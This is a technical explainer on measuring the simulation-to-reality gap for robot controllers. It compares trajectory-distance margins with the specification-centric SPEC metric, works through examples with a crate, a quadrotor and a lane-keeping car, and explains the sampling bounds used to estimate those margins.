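# Measuring the gap between simulation and reality against a specification, and designing cautious controllers from it

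## Traces, specifications and safety margins

Engineers usually design the software that steers a robot, a drone or a self-driving car in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a computer can run thousands of trials in a day. This software, called a controller, then runs on a real machine that behaves somewhat differently from the simulated one. Roboticists call the difference the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap. Before engineers can trust the controller, they have to measure the gap and leave a safety margin large enough to cover it.

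Suppose a wheeled robot's simulated path passes 0.3 m from a crate, but on the real floor the robot can stray up to 0.4 m from its simulated position. The plan can't be called safe, because an error of 0.4 m towards the crate would put the robot 0.1 m inside it. On the same evidence, a path that passes 0.5 m from the crate would be safe. But if the robot only strays away from the crate, or only strays at the far end of the room, the original plan is safe and the wider path is unnecessary. The margin the plan needs therefore depends on what the 0.4 m measures.

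The model is the set of equations, or the simulator, in which the engineer designs the controller. The system is what the controller will run on, which is either hardware or, in some experiments, a more detailed simulator that stands in for it. Each run of the model or the system produces a trace, the recorded sequence of states (positions, speeds, headings) over time. A specification is a formal statement of which traces are acceptable. *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a way of dividing all possible traces into those that pass and those that fail.

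The most common kind in this field is the reach-avoid specification, which requires a system to reach a target set of states while staying out of a forbidden set. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers for Systems* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a requirement that the state lie outside an avoid set A(t) and inside a reach set R(t) at every time step t. A requirement to reach the goal eventually fits this form if R(t) contains all the states from which the goal can still be reached in the time left.

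### Where the mismatch comes from

In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (*Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, 2025), Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues sort the causes of the gap into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Most simulators treat a robot's links as rigid and reduce contact to points with simple friction, whereas real links bend, materials deform and friction changes with speed. Few simulators include the battery, so when the voltage sags under load, the real motors deliver less torque than the controller relies on. Simulated sensors tend to add Gaussian noise of fixed variance, but a real depth camera's noise depends on the range and the surface in view, and its errors are correlated over time.

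Actuation adds errors because simulated motors produce torque instantly, while real motors lag and their drive electronics add a further delay of some hundreds of microseconds. System design introduces timing errors, among others. Messages inside the robot can arrive late or not at all, and a control loop may run at a different frequency on the robot than in simulation.

In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap in this sense from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a controller's average scores in simulation and on the robot. A robust controller may score about the same in both even if the simulator models friction badly. They argue that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. That is a good reason to measure the mismatch by its effect on the task, which requires a way to score a trace.

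### Scoring a trace

The signed distance from a state x to a set K preserves the margin by which a trace passed, which a yes-or-no verdict discards. In the convention of Ghosh and colleagues, h(x, K) is the distance from x to K when x lies outside K, and minus the distance to the nearest point outside K when x lies inside. If K is the crate, a robot 0.3 m from it has h = 0.3. The definition also covers positions inside the crate, though a robot cannot physically be there, and a robot 0.1 m inside would have h = −0.1.

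Signal temporal logic (STL) extends this from one state to a whole trace. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain, its basic statements, the predicates, compare some real-valued function of the state with a threshold. Operators such as "always" and "eventually" then fix when those statements must hold, if necessary within a stated window of time. Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the rules for computing it:

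- For a predicate such as "the state is in K", robustness is the distance to the nearest point outside K if the state is in K, and minus the distance to K if it is not. This is −h(x, K).
- "Not" flips the sign, so "the state is outside K" has robustness h(x, K).
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the time steps in question.
- "Eventually" takes the largest.

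In this example, the crate fills the rectangle from x = 1 to 3 m and y = −1 to 0 m, and the target is a disc of radius 0.5 m around (5, 0). We treat the robot as a point. The specification is "always outside the crate, and eventually inside the target", and the simulated trace has five states.

| Step | Position (m) | "Outside the crate" | "Inside the target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.0 | −4.5 |
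| 1 | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | −3.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0.3) | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| 3 | (3, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 | (5, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The value of "always outside the crate" is the smallest entry in its column, 0.3, and the value of "eventually inside the target" is the largest entry in its column, 0.5. Joining them with "and" gives the smaller of the two, so the robustness of the trace is 0.3, determined by step 2 alone.

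Jakšić and colleagues define the robustness of a trace geometrically, as its signed distance to the set of accepted traces. This is how far the trace must move to change the verdict. Moving step 2 down by 0.3 m brings the robot into contact with the crate, and no smaller move at any step makes the run fail. The STL rules do not always give this exact distance, because they calculate robustness from the way the formula is written. For example, "the robot is inside the crate or outside it" is true of every trace, so no move can make it false, yet the rules assign it a finite robustness.

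### The worst-case margin

The idea of a distance between two whole systems came from program verification. Computer scientists check a large program by replacing it with a smaller one that behaves identically. The classical relations between programs (simulation and its two-way version, bisimulation) require the observed behaviour to match exactly. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, argued that exact matching is too restrictive for systems that interact with the physical world. They replaced it with a measured distance, and the exact relations are the special case where that distance is zero.

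Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, applies the idea to control. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision d if their states can be paired so that paired states give outputs no more than d apart, and so that for any move either system can make from a paired state under any action, the other can take the same action and reach a state paired with the first system's new state. The outputs can therefore stay within d of each other however long the run lasts.

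Ghosh and colleagues use a more direct quantity, the standard simulation metric. Run the same controller from the same initial state on the model and on the system, and note the largest separation at any time step. Then take the worst case over all environments and all controllers that the design method might produce. With m(t) for the state of the model and s(t) for the state of the system,

d = max over environments, controllers and times t of ‖s(t) − m(t)‖.

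Suppose an engineer knows d. Tightening, which means making the specification stricter in simulation by a margin, then works as follows.

1. Enlarge the forbidden set by d, adding every point within d of it.
2. Shrink the target by d, keeping only those points whose entire surroundings out to distance d belong to the target.
3. Find a controller whose trace on the model satisfies the stricter specification.
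4. Run that controller on the system.

The proof that step 4 is safe needs only the triangle inequality. Pick any time t and any point a of the original forbidden set. Since the model stayed out of the enlarged set, ‖m(t) − a‖ > d. The triangle inequality gives

‖m(t) − a‖ ≤ ‖m(t) − s(t)‖ + ‖s(t) − a‖,

and the first term on the right is at most d. So ‖s(t) − a‖ ≥ ‖m(t) − a‖ − ‖m(t) − s(t)‖ > d − d = 0. The system is some positive distance from a, and since a was arbitrary, the system is outside the forbidden set. For the target, take a moment when the model is inside the shrunken version and let a be any point *outside* the original target. The same three lines show that the system cannot be at a, so at that moment the system is in the target.

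With d = 0.4 m, the trace in the table fails the stricter specification because step 2 lies inside the enlarged crate. The target shrinks to a disc of radius 0.1 m, which the trace still reaches. Moving step 2 to (2, 0.5) fixes the plan, and the real robot then stays at least 0.1 m from the crate at every step, whatever the direction of the error. If d were 0.6 m, the target would disappear and no controller could pass. The method usually fails in this way, by rejecting every controller rather than approving a dangerous one.

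Girard proves the corresponding result for approximately bisimilar systems and describes how to use feedback to transfer the model's controller to the real system. At each step, the transferred controller measures the real state, looks up the model states paired with it, and takes an action that the model's controller permits in one of them. When the goal is to reach a target, it picks the paired state from which the model's controller needs the fewest steps, and the real system then needs no more steps than that.

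He also bounds how much this caution restricts the controller when the task is only to stay in a safe set. If the engineer starts from the most permissive safe controller on the tightened model, the resulting controller permits every action that the most permissive controller for the real system would permit with the safe set shrunk by 2d. A margin of 0.4 m therefore never rules out an action that would have let the robot keep more than 0.8 m of clearance indefinitely. This guarantee helps somewhat in a warehouse but very little in a corridor 1.5 m wide, where the robot is always within 0.75 m of a wall.

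### Equal distance, opposite consequences

Two real runs could match the simulated trace in the table everywhere except at step 2. In one run, the robot swings wide to (2, 0.7). In the other, it cuts in to (2, −0.1), which is inside the crate. Both positions are 0.4 m from the simulated one, so both runs have a trajectory distance of 0.4 m from the simulation.

The wide run has robustness 0.5, higher than the simulated 0.3 (step 3 and the target now determine the value). The run that cuts in collides and has robustness −0.1. The robustness gap is the robustness of the simulated trace minus that of the paired real trace, so it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the wide run and 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 for the run that cuts in. A positive gap means that reality was worse than the simulation. If the robot only ever swings wide, a designer who relies on the worst-case distance still adds a 0.4 m margin, with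 no benefit.

Timing errors make the same point. A robot that runs ahead of schedule and stands at (2.4, 0.3) at step 2 is also 0.4 m off, with a robustness gap of zero. (The Skorokhod metric, which stretches the clock of one trace before comparing positions, softens this particular penalty.)

The robustness gap can never be larger in size than the largest pointwise distance between the two traces, provided that the predicates are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that a predicate's value changes by no more than the state moves. Qin and colleagues prove this by working up through the formula. Signed distance satisfies the condition: a robot that moves 0.4 m cannot change its clearance by more than 0.4 m. Now take a list of numbers and change each by at most d. Its smallest entry changes by at most d, and so does its largest. "And", "always" and "eventually" only ever take smallest and largest entries,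 so no layer of the formula can amplify the difference, and

|ρ(simulated) − ρ(real)| ≤ max over t of ‖s(t) − m(t)‖.

The run that cuts in attains the bound of 0.4 exactly. The condition on predicates is easy to violate by accident. For example, scoring clearance with a function that changes up to L times as fast as the state increases the bound to L times the distance.

A bound g on the robustness gap therefore also serves as a margin, because the real robustness is above zero whenever the simulated robustness is above g. This version of tightening works for any STL formula, and g is never larger than the d of the previous section when both are worst cases over the same runs.

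An experiment by Qin and colleagues shows how much smaller it can be. They simulated a Dubins car, a point vehicle with a simple steering law, under two different feedback controllers and asked what the first version's behaviour implied about the second's. The specification required the car to be in a series of 50 regions on time. From 3,000 calibration runs they found that the first car had robustness of at least 0.30, and that the two cars stayed within 0.71 of each other, each with probability 95 per cent. Subtracting gives a robustness of at least −0.41 for the second car, with probability 90 per cent, which is too low to certify that it meets the specification. The bound they computed directly from the second car's own runs was +0.11, so the inequality held.

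Some researchers still defend trajectory distance because it can be reused. Ghosh and colleagues, who set out to replace it as the standard metric, grant that a distance that ignores the specification carries over to new tasks and environments, while a task-specific measure is less general. Qin and colleagues object to task-specific comparisons because two systems can agree on one specification while moving in completely different ways. A team that gives its robot a new job every week might reasonably accept the wider margin that trajectory distance requires, but the argument for it is weak when the robot has one fixed job. SPEC, the metric that Ghosh and colleagues propose, moves even further from trajectory distance by counting only runs that satisfy the specification on the model but violate it on the system.

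### Bounds from a finite number of runs

Everything so far has assumed that the worst-case gap is known. If a machine's equations are unknown, the maximum gap over every environment and controller can't be computed. A team can instead run N paired trials, compute the gap in each and keep the largest. The statistics are the same whether the gap is measured by trajectory distance or by robustness.

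*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) gives the guarantee for this number. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of new cases will exceed the largest of N independent values. The authors derive it from scenario optimization, a general theory of replacing infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them, but a direct argument is enough for a single number. Let q be the level that exactly a fraction ε of all cases exceed. More than a fraction ε can exceed the sampled maximum only if all N draws are at or below q. The draws are independent and each is at or below q with probability 1 − ε, so they all are with probability (1 − ε)^N.

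Two separate kinds of failure are in play. The violation level ε is the fraction of new cases that may break the bound even when all went well. The other number, β, is the chance that the sample was misleading and the bound is worse than that. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ the team needs (0.99)^N ≤ 10⁻⁶, which means

N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.99) = 13.816 / 0.01005 ≈ 1,374.6,

or 1,375 runs. Ghosh and colleagues ask for the same ε and β and sample 2,964 scenarios, because they use a looser general formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1). Confidence is cheap: cutting β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the count, to 2,750. A smaller ε is expensive, since 0.001 in place of 0.01 raises the count to 13,809. That is nothing for a pair of simulators and a great deal for a team with one robot and a person to reset it.

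Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Qin and colleagues use for the same purpose, needs fewer runs for a weaker promise. Sort the k measured values from smallest to largest and take the one in position

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new value will be no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − ε. The reason is symmetry. If the new value comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, and so it falls among the lowest p with probability at least p/(k + 1). If p comes out larger than k, the bound is infinite and the team needs more data.

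For ε = 0.01, the conformal rule needs at least 99 runs to give a finite answer, compared with 1,375 before. It needs fewer because its 99 per cent probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. With 99 runs, the margin is the largest value, and by the earlier formula there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that more than 1 per cent of new cases exceed it. With 1,375 runs, the margin is the 1,363rd smallest value, which is tighter than using the largest but lacks the one-in-a-million assurance.

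In the Dubins car experiment, with ε = 0.05, the conformal bound on trajectory distance was 0.78 from 50 runs and 0.71 from 3,000. On 1,000 fresh test runs, the 50-run bound covered 98.7 per cent and the 3,000-run bound covered 95.2 per cent. In this experiment, the smaller sample increased the safety margin but did not reduce safety.

Both rules depend on the strong assumption that the test cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use. Runs on a dry floor cannot be used to predict failures on a wet one, and the wear and temperature effects that Aljalbout and colleagues list slowly change the distribution even when the task stays the same. Akella and colleagues draw pairs of states and inputs from one fixed distribution, and they expect much of the future work to be constructing a suitable one for each new robot. They also count each control step as one case,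 while Ghosh and colleagues count a whole run, so a 1 per cent failure rate means far more failures over a long drive under Akella and colleagues' count. If an adversary chooses the inputs, there is no distribution to sample from, so Qin and colleagues bound the distance for the worst input separately, by testing on a grid and estimating how fast the distance can change between grid points.

The design process can also break the assumption. Ghosh and colleagues found this with a simulated quadrotor. They estimated a worst-case distance from randomly chosen controllers, and it was valid, with high probability, for another randomly chosen controller. But random controllers rarely satisfy the tightened specification on the model, and the designer wants one that does. The sample gave no assurance about those controllers, so they drew the test controllers only from those that already succeed on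 the model.

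## A metric that counts only runs that fail in reality

Trajectory distance sets the safety margin to the largest separation between the simulated path and the real one, whether or not that separation causes a failure. To decide how far a simulated plan should stay from a crate, an engineer only needs to consider the plans that pass in simulation but fail on the real machine. SPEC, the specification-centric simulation metric of Ghosh and colleagues, is the largest margin by which any of those plans passes in simulation. If the engineer requires a larger margin than that, none of those plans gets through.

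An earlier paper by the same five researchers, *Context-Specific Validation of Data-Driven Models* (Bansal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), argued that a model only has to match the system under the controllers that an engineer would design for the task. They fitted a linear model to data from a simulated pendulum and used it to design controllers that bring the pendulum to a chosen angle. The model and the pendulum moved very differently under arbitrary inputs but stayed much closer under the task's controllers. Under those controllers, the worst difference between their final states was 0.3 radians. But this is still a distance between two traces, so a real pendulum that ended nearer to the chosen angle than the model did would count as a mismatch.

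### Which runs count

In the vocabulary of Ghosh and colleagues, an environment is a starting state together with the avoid set A(t) and the reach set R(t) for every time step. The engineer also fixes a family of controllers, for example all linear feedback controllers. For one controller in one environment, let m(t) be the model's trace, and let its clearance be

c = min over t of min{ h(m(t), A(t)), −h(m(t), R(t)) }.

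Here h(m(t), A(t)) is the distance from the model to the forbidden set, and −h(m(t), R(t)) is how deep the model lies inside the reach set. At a step with no forbidden set or no reach requirement, the corresponding term is infinite. By the STL rules given earlier, c is simply the robustness of the simulated trace. Then

SPEC is the maximum, over environments and over controllers that pass on the model, of a quantity that equals c if the system fails and 0 if it passes.

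In the crate example, A(t) is the crate at every step, and R(t) is the target disc at the last step only. The simulated trace passes 0.3 m from the crate and ends 0.5 m inside the target, so its clearance is the smaller distance, 0.3 m. The real run that swung wide met the specification and contributes 0, while the run that cut in hit the crate and contributes 0.3. If a tighter plan with a clearance of 0.2 also failed, it would contribute 0.2 and leave SPEC unchanged, because SPEC is the largest contribution. SPEC is therefore 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the trajectory distance, and the engineer rejects every plan that comes within 0.3 m of the crate.

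Ghosh and colleagues list four differences between SPEC and trajectory distance, and two affect which runs count toward the maximum. Trajectory distance takes the worst case over every controller in the family. SPEC leaves out controllers that fail on the model, since nobody would deploy them. It also assigns zero to any run in which the system passes, however far the system strays from the model, because such a run is no reason to reject the plan.

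The remaining two concern what to measure once a run has failed. Suppose a wheel slips at step 2 and the real robot skids 5 m into a second crate. The trajectory distance is then 5 m, and a margin that large would rule out every possible plan in this building. SPEC instead measures the distance from the model's trace to the forbidden and target sets. The simulated plan had a clearance of 0.3, so a margin of 0.3 is enough to reject it, regardless of where the real robot ended up. SPEC also takes the smallest value over time, whereas trajectory distance takes the largest. A trace fails the stricter test if any single step violates it, so the step with the smallest value determines the margin needed to reject the plan.

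SPEC is never larger than the trajectory distance over the same runs. In a failing run the real robustness is zero or negative, so the simulated robustness c is no larger than the robustness gap, which is c minus the real robustness. That gap is at most the largest separation between the simulated and real traces.

### Why the margin is sound, and why no smaller one is

Enlarging every avoid set and shrinking every reach set by SPEC gives a stricter test. Ghosh and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that any controller that passes this test on the model will pass the original test on the system. Their proof is by contradiction and starts by supposing that some controller passes the stricter test on the model but fails the original test on the system.

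1. Its model trace passes the stricter test, so its clearance c is greater than SPEC.
2. A trace that passes the stricter test also passes the original one, so this controller is among those over which SPEC takes its maximum.
3. The system fails, so the run enters that maximum with the value c. Hence c is at most SPEC, which contradicts step 1.

SPEC is the highest simulated score at which a real failure occurs, so by definition no real failure has a higher simulated score. The corresponding proof for trajectory distance used the triangle inequality to extend a guarantee from one path to a neighbouring one. The proof for SPEC doesn't compare the two paths, so the result holds even if the model is a very poor likeness of the system.

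The same fact also makes the metric weak, because SPEC is small only if clearance in simulation predicts success in reality. If a robot crashes whenever the sun dazzles its camera, plans with generous clearance fail about as often as tight ones. SPEC then rises towards the largest clearance that any plan achieves, and the stricter test rejects almost every plan, which is still safe but useless.

Step 2 follows automatically if the family of controllers stays the same when the specification changes, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a planner that returns a single best route for each specification may go round the other side of the room when told to keep further from the crate. It would never have produced that route under the original specification, so the maximum didn't include the route and the proof doesn't cover it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore require every controller that passes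 the stricter test to be among those that pass the original one. They note that the set of all control sequences meets this requirement, as do linear feedback controllers and optimisation schemes that look for any feasible solution.

Their Theorem 1 shows that SPEC is also the smallest margin that works. It assumes a slightly stronger form of the same condition: every controller that passes with margin d₁ also passes with any smaller margin d₂.

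A margin d smaller than SPEC is not sound. Some environment and controller attain the maximum in the definition, so there the model has a clearance of exactly SPEC and the real system fails. Since SPEC is greater than d, this controller passes the test tightened by d and then fails in reality. A margin larger than SPEC is sound, but by nesting, every controller approved under it is also approved under SPEC. Among sound margins, SPEC therefore gives the engineer the largest set of approved controllers and the largest set of environments with at least one approved controller.

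The theorem only ranks uniform margins, which use a single number for all environments, all time steps and both kinds of set. A robot that sometimes clips crates but never misses its target would therefore still have its target shrunk. Margins that vary with the state can do better, and a later section covers them. The theorem also requires every approved controller to be safe on the system, which is more than some engineers need, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. An environment is usable as long as the engineer can find one safe controller for it.

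### Estimating SPEC from runs

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly when the system's equations are unknown. Ghosh and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw N environments at random.
2. In each one, draw a controller at random from those that pass on the model. The simplest way is to draw from the whole family, try each candidate on the model, and discard it if it fails. If no controller passes, record a zero and go to the next environment.
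3. Run the controller on the model and on the system.
4. Record zero if the system passes, and the model's clearance if the system fails.
5. Take the largest of the N values as the estimate.

The discarded candidates in step 2 cost nothing on the real machine, because they run only on the model.

As before, the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of new pairs of environment and controller, drawn in the same way, will have a value above the estimate. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the general formula of Ghosh and colleagues requires 2,964 runs. That formula allows for several unknowns, but SPEC has only one, the margin itself, so the direct argument for a single number applies and 1,375 runs are enough. With 2,964 runs, the direct argument gives a violation level of about 0.0047 at the same confidence, less than half the 0.01 stated in the paper.

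Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a way to save runs on the system. Once a run has failed on the system with a clearance of 0.2 on the model, only a failure with a larger clearance can raise the maximum, so later controllers can be drawn from those that pass a test tightened by 0.2. But the bound requires draws from a single fixed distribution, and tightening the test changes the distribution. An easy fix is to draw every pair as before, run it on the model, and skip the system run if the model's clearance is no higher than the current maximum. This gives the same final answer as the full set of runs, so the guarantee still holds.

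The largest distance found by random sampling can still be well below the true maximum, because the bound limits how often new cases exceed the estimate but not by how much. Bansal and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 and preferred Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the distances measured so far and picks the next test where a large distance looks most likely. On the pendulum, Bayesian optimisation came within 1 per cent of the true maximum after three samples, while random sampling needed 60 to come within 2.5 per cent. In a test with a simulated car, it also found a larger maximum than random sampling.

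Their convergence guarantee, however, assumes that the distance behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, a family of random functions that are continuous in their version. SPEC isn't continuous, because the recorded value jumps from zero to the full clearance when a gradual change in the environment makes the system start to fail. Ghosh and colleagues mention Bayesian optimisation as an option for SPEC but warn that formal guarantees might be hard to obtain.

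Testing on hardware is more awkward because the informative runs are the ones that fail. Ghosh's doctoral dissertation, *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), proposes some ways around this. A team can mark a patch of floor as forbidden but leave it empty, so that a "collision" does no damage. It can also reuse data from other experiments, or have a person take over when a run becomes dangerous.

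Ghosh also argues that sensor noise won't affect the result, because the calculation needs only a verdict on the real run, not a precise record of its path. This is true for most runs, but a noisy position sensor can get the verdict wrong when a robot passes within a centimetre of the forbidden patch. The cautious policy is to count doubtful runs and human takeovers as failures, which can only raise the margin.

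### Tests on simulated systems

Ghosh and colleagues tried SPEC in three settings. In each, the "system" was itself a simulation, either a second set of equations or a more detailed simulator.

| Test | Trajectory distance, all controllers | Trajectory distance, controllers that pass on the model | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state linear system | 0.43 | not reported | 0 |
| Quadrotor, model weaker than system | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
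| Quadrotor, model stronger than system | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Lane-keeping car | not reported | not reported | 0.34 m |

The linear system is small enough to check by hand. It has two state variables and one input u:

- System: x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + u(t), and x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₂(t).
- Model: x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + u(t), and x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₂(t) + 0.1u(t).

The only mistake in the model is the term 0.1u(t), which makes x₂ respond to the input. The system starts at (0, 0) and must end within 0.5 of a target (x₁*, 0) after 20 steps, where x₁* can be anything from −4 to 4. The controllers are linear quadratic regulators, a standard design that trades off error against control effort, and they differ only in how heavily they penalise error.

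The trajectory distance of 0.43 comes from the wrong term in the model. Holding x₁ at 4 requires an input of −4. In the model, that input pushes x₂ down until it settles at −0.4/0.9, or about −0.44, while in the system x₂ stays at zero.

Tightening by 0.43 shrinks the target's radius from 0.5 to 0.07. Ghosh and colleagues remark that few tasks are likely to remain feasible after this, and we can estimate roughly how few from the equations. A controller that holds the model steady at x₁* leaves x₂ at −x₁*/9, which is inside the smaller radius only if x₁* is between −0.63 and 0.63, about a sixth of the original range.

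SPEC is zero because the system passes whenever the model does. Given the same inputs, x₁ is identical in both, while x₂ is exactly on target in the system and usually off target in the model. The system therefore always ends at least as close to the target as the model does. The sampling procedure found the zero value from 2,964 runs without access to the system's equations.

A SPEC of zero, however, means only that every controller that passed on the model also passed on the system in all the sampled cases. An engineer could reach the same conclusion without any theory of metrics by testing the untightened controllers 2,964 times and seeing no failures.

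#### The quadrotor

The quadrotor test concerns altitude only. The vehicle must stay between 0.5 and 2.5 m for 100 steps of 0.01 s, starting anywhere in that band with a vertical speed between −3 and 4 m/s. Its acceleration is ku − 9.8, where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The model uses the same equations with a different k. To sample controllers that keep the model in the band, the researchers computed the set of states from which this is possible. They applied random thrust well inside this set and, near its edge, switched to the thrust that preserves safety.

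When the model's k is too small, the real quadrotor has more thrust than the model, and SPEC came out as zero. Ghosh and colleagues explain that any controller safe for the weaker vehicle is safe for the stronger one. This holds for a controller that reacts to altitude, since cutting the thrust near the ceiling has the same effect on both vehicles, and full thrust near the floor works better on the stronger one. It does not hold for a fixed sequence of thrusts, because a sequence that takes the model to just below the ceiling would drive the stronger vehicle into the ceiling.

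When the model's k is too large, the engineer expects thrust that the vehicle doesn't have, and some controllers that pass on the model fail on the system. SPEC was 0.1, and the trajectory distance was 0.49. The permitted band is 2 m high, so a margin of 0.1 at each end leaves 1.8 m, while a margin of 0.49 leaves only 1.02 m. In the plots of Ghosh and colleagues, both margins gave sets of starting states from which the system can stay safe, but the set for SPEC was far larger. Both sets of equations were known, so Ghosh later repeated the comparison with exact values of the two metrics, and SPEC kept its advantage.

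For the quadrotor, the largest sampled trajectory distance was 0.50 among controllers that pass on the model and 0.30 across the whole family. The true maximum can't be larger for the controllers that pass, because they are a subset of the family. Ghosh and colleagues' explanation is that controllers with a large distance can be rarer in the whole family than among those that pass. This illustrates the warning by Bansal and colleagues. At least one controller in the family had a distance of 0.50, so the sampled maximum of 0.30 was at least 0.20 too low.

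#### The lane-keeping car

The most realistic test used the car simulator Webots as the system. The model was a bicycle model, a few equations for position, speed and heading that leave out friction and tyre slip. The task was to stay within 0.5 m of the lane centre for about 6 seconds, at up to 10 km/h. The car started from rest, within 0.2 m of the centre and pointing up to 45 degrees to either side. Another car drove at a random position 6.25 to 8 m ahead of it and up to 2 m to the left or right.

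In Webots the car found the lane with a camera and image-processing software. Its controller steered towards the centre of the detected lane, and slowed to a stop if the software detected no lane. There was only one controller, so each sample was a random choice of starting positions.

The car left its lane in 445 of the 2,964 scenarios, or 15 per cent. The largest clearance among these failures was 0.34 m, which leaves the model a strip of 0.16 m on each side of the centre. Ghosh and colleagues show one scenario in which the model stays inside this strip and the Webots car leaves it but remains within the original 0.5 m.

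The paper does not report how many scenarios pass the stricter test. Some must fail, because the car may start up to 0.2 m from the centre and the test applies from the first step. If starting positions are spread evenly, a fifth of the scenarios fail before the car moves.

All 445 failures came from the lane detection. In the scenario that Ghosh and colleagues analyse, the car starts at 45 degrees to the road and the car in front blocks the camera's view of the rightmost lane. The software then mistakes the leftmost lane for the centre one, and the car steers out of its lane. The controller's fallback doesn't help because it triggers only when the software detects no lane at all.

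The researchers present this as a strength of SPEC, and in one respect it is, because the metric picked up the camera's errors and pointed to the scenarios that caused them even though the bicycle model doesn't include a camera. But the case also resembles that of the dazzled robot, since how well the bicycle model follows the centre line has little to do with whether a parked or passing car hides a lane marking. The margin therefore has to be large to exclude the failures. Better lane detection would probably help more than any choice of metric.

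### What the 1 per cent covers

Proposition 3 of Ghosh and colleagues bounds the probability that a randomly drawn pair of environment and controller passes the tightened test on the model and then fails on the system. With ε = 0.01, this probability is at most 1 per cent. That doesn't guarantee that at most 1 per cent of approved controllers will fail, because pairs that fail the tightened test count towards the other 99 per cent, although the engineer would never have used them.

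Suppose that a fraction q of all sampled pairs pass the tightened test. Joint failures make up at most a fraction ε of all pairs, so among the pairs that pass,

failure rate ≤ ε / q.

If half of the pairs pass, up to 2 per cent of the approved ones may fail. If a tenth pass, the limit rises to 10 per cent. If only one in a hundred passes, it is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The true failure rates may be much lower, but the engineer's 2,964 runs establish only these upper limits.

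The problem gets worse as the margin grows, because fewer pairs meet a larger margin. Environments where no controller can succeed also weaken the guarantee. For example, a quadrotor that starts at the 0.5 m limit and is already falling will leave the permitted band whatever its controller does. The algorithm finds no passing controller, records a zero, and counts the case as a success.

Whether a pair passes the tightened test depends only on the model, so an engineer can estimate q with as many simulated runs as the computer allows. One remedy is to choose a smaller ε at the start. To keep failures among approved pairs below 1 per cent when q is 0.1, ε has to be 0.001, which takes 13,809 runs by the direct argument and about 29,600 by the formula in the paper.

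Another remedy, which needs a tenth as many runs as the first, is to test again after setting the margin. The engineer draws 1,375 fresh pairs from those that pass the tightened test and runs them on the system. If none fails, the direct argument applies to the pairs that pass the tightened test, and their failure rate is at most 1 per cent, with the same one-in-a-million chance of error. If some fail, the margin was too small.

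Both remedies still assume that the controller on the real machine is drawn at random from the approved ones. Engineers usually pick the fastest or most economical one instead, and it may be atypical in the respects that matter. A later section on the drawbacks of caution deals with that choice.

### Reuse across tasks against tightness

The smaller margin holds for only one family of environments. When the task changes, different runs count as failures, and the engineer has to compute SPEC again. Ghosh and colleagues accept this limitation because a metric that rejects nearly every controller is of limited use, even if it applies to more tasks.

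Adding environments to the family makes SPEC more general, but can also make it as loose as the metric based on the largest separation between model and system. Take the run with the largest separation, d, and suppose it occurs at step t*, when the system is at the point s(t*). Add to the family an environment with the same starting state and no target, in which the only forbidden point is s(t*), and only at step t*. The model passes with a clearance of exactly d, but the system fails because it is on the forbidden point. If the same controller is allowed in this environment, SPEC is therefore at least d. It is also at most d, by the inequality shown earlier, so the two metrics are equal.

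SPEC thus equals the trajectory distance if obstacles can appear anywhere at any time. It can be smaller only when the engineer knows in advance where obstacles and targets can be.

In some applications, nobody can write down the full specification. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (2024) addresses such cases by transferring control logic from one system to another using approximate simulation relations, which keep the two systems' outputs close without reference to any task. SPEC cannot be used there, because without a specification no run counts as a failure.

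When a task changes in a known way, a team can sometimes reuse its old runs. If the only change is an added crate, every controller that passes the new test on the model also passed the old one. A team that kept its traces and would use the same controllers and starting states can therefore score those traces again without running the robot again. Removing or moving a crate, however, admits controllers that failed the old test on the model. The team never ran those controllers on the system, so it needs new runs.

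### Specifications other than reach-avoid

Ghosh and colleagues define SPEC only for reach-avoid specifications and leave more general ones to future work. Much of the extension to any STL formula is straightforward because the soundness proof assumes little about the specification. The extension replaces the clearance c with the STL robustness of the model's trace and defines the margin as the highest simulated robustness among runs that violate the formula on the system. A controller whose simulated robustness exceeds the margin can't fail, for the same reason as before.

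The sampling bound also still applies, since it concerns only the largest of N numbers. But the engineer can no longer just enlarge the crates and shrink the targets. For a formula such as "visit the charger within ten minutes of every low-battery warning", the engineer needs a design method that can guarantee a given level of robustness on the model, and such methods are harder to find than planners that avoid obstacles.

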